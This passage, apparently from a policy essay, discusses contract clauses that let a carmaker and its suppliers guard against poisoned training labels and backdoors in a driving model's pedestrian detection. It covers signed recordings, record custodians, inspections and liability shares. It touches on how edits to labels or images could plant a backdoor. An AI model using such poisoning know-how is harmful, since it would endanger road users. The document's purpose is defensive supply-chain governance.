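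The outcome of this case depends on whether the records were kept. The custodian has the recordings and the signatures that the computer in the filming car made during the drive. The edited pictures fail the signature check, so investigators can find them without the vendor's help. The European Commission's clauses require the supplier to hand over datasets on the buyer's first request, but a supplier that has closed can't do so. The custodian therefore has to receive the records while the vendor is still in business.

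The draft fails if the vendor signed the recordings only on delivery, because the edited pictures would then have valid signatures. The software company should insist on signatures made in the car, and it has to do so before filming starts.

The vendor cannot pay even if the records are good, so the other companies bear its share of the loss. The vendor's other customers may also have trained models on the same pictures, and the carmaker does not know who they are. The vendor could have deposited a sealed customer list with the custodian, although many vendors would probably refuse.

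### Small vendors, trade secrets and paperwork

Small vendors may be unable to meet these duties. Schnurr warns that requests from many customers can add up to a significant burden, and that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses if the demands seem uncertain or excessive. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the research series that included Schnurr's paper. Both have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but the concern applies equally to a small labelling firm.

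The draft reduces the burden by having the customer pay for the controls. The $100,000 control from the earlier example would cost 10 cents per image on an order of one million images. If many carmakers used the same wording, a contractor could also show one inspection report to all its customers. Schnurr suggests judging a request by how much the supplier's contribution affects the risk of the final system. That would justify strict rules for pedestrian labels and lighter ones for labels on parked cars.

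The objection is valid against the 24-hour limit. A firm with five employees can't promise to respond every weekend, and one working day would be fairer while the model is still in development and no car depends on it. Some small firms will still refuse to sign. If their customers moved to a few large annotation companies, an intruder in one of them could reach many more models.

Suppliers also worry that audits expose trade secrets. A labelling company's instructions and working methods may be most of what distinguishes it from its competitors. But the Tier 1 only needs to know whether one person can delete a box alone, and an outside inspector can check this and report a yes or no without showing the Tier 1 the instructions. Schnurr proposes a trusted third party for the same reason, and suggests that the EU's future model contract terms could standardise the arrangement.

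The timing of the request also matters, because a contractor that has signed the inspection clause has already agreed to be inspected. New York's hiring vendors could refuse audits because the law gave them no duties. Relying on an inspector carries risks, since the laboratory will learn the weaknesses of several competing suppliers and become an attractive target. The laboratory also works for the Tier 1, which wants the product released. Sending the report to the carmaker and the Tier 1 at the same time makes a bad result harder to hide.

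The objection about paperwork is the hardest to answer, because a supplier with good writers could do well on an audit or a questionnaire without protecting anything. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 hiring audits that companies filed under the New York law. The analysis found widespread under-reporting, with missing data and opaque methods. The CISA questionnaire has 316 detailed tasks, but a supplier that answers yes to a general question can skip many of them.

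The draft therefore mostly requires evidence the work itself produces, such as an edit history or a test result, and has the inspector try to change a label. That attempt might take an hour, and it shows more than a written policy does. The companies will still be tempted to fill in the cells and forget them, especially those for yearly tests of old models, which bring in no revenue.

Companies that find ten rows too many should keep the rows on data changes, record retention and notification, because nobody can recreate an edit history that was never kept. Someone can still test a model or inspect an office later.

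### Leaving everything with the Tier 1

Instead of using the matrix, the carmaker could write one sentence making the Tier 1 responsible for every defect in the braking system, whatever its source. Carmakers already buy most parts in much this way, and it has advantages. The carmaker has one company to call and one contract to enforce. The Tier 1 can change its methods when attackers change theirs, without renegotiating a matrix. Suppliers share their secrets only with their direct customers, and no duty can go unassigned.

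It also avoids the need to trace the backdoor, because the Tier 1 would owe the money even if nobody found the source. A Tier 1 that could pay for the full harm in the earlier example would therefore gain by paying the contractor for the $100,000 control.

But the Tier 1 will do this only if it thinks the risk is real and knows that the contractor exists. No case in a production car is publicly known, so a manager could easily put the probability at zero. One supplier told Heyn and colleagues that customers' requirements are often as abstract as "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". A sentence that makes the Tier 1 liable for everything is similar, because it sets a goal without giving the Tier 1 access to anyone's edit history. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that in hiring systems no single company can see enough to audit the whole system, even when all the others cooperate.

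A promise to pay would also do little to convince the approval authority that the carmaker manages the risks from its suppliers.

The two approaches can be combined. The Tier 1 could be liable to the carmaker for the whole cost, replacing the fixed shares, while every contract keeps the rows on data changes, retention and notification. The Tier 1 would then have a strong reason to prevent poisoning and the records to investigate it. Carmakers with a large, solvent Tier 1 should probably prefer this to the full draft. If the Tier 1 itself also films the roads, labels the footage and trains the model from scratch, it holds nearly all the evidence, and the carmaker needs little more than an inspection, a deposit of the records and a duty to warn.
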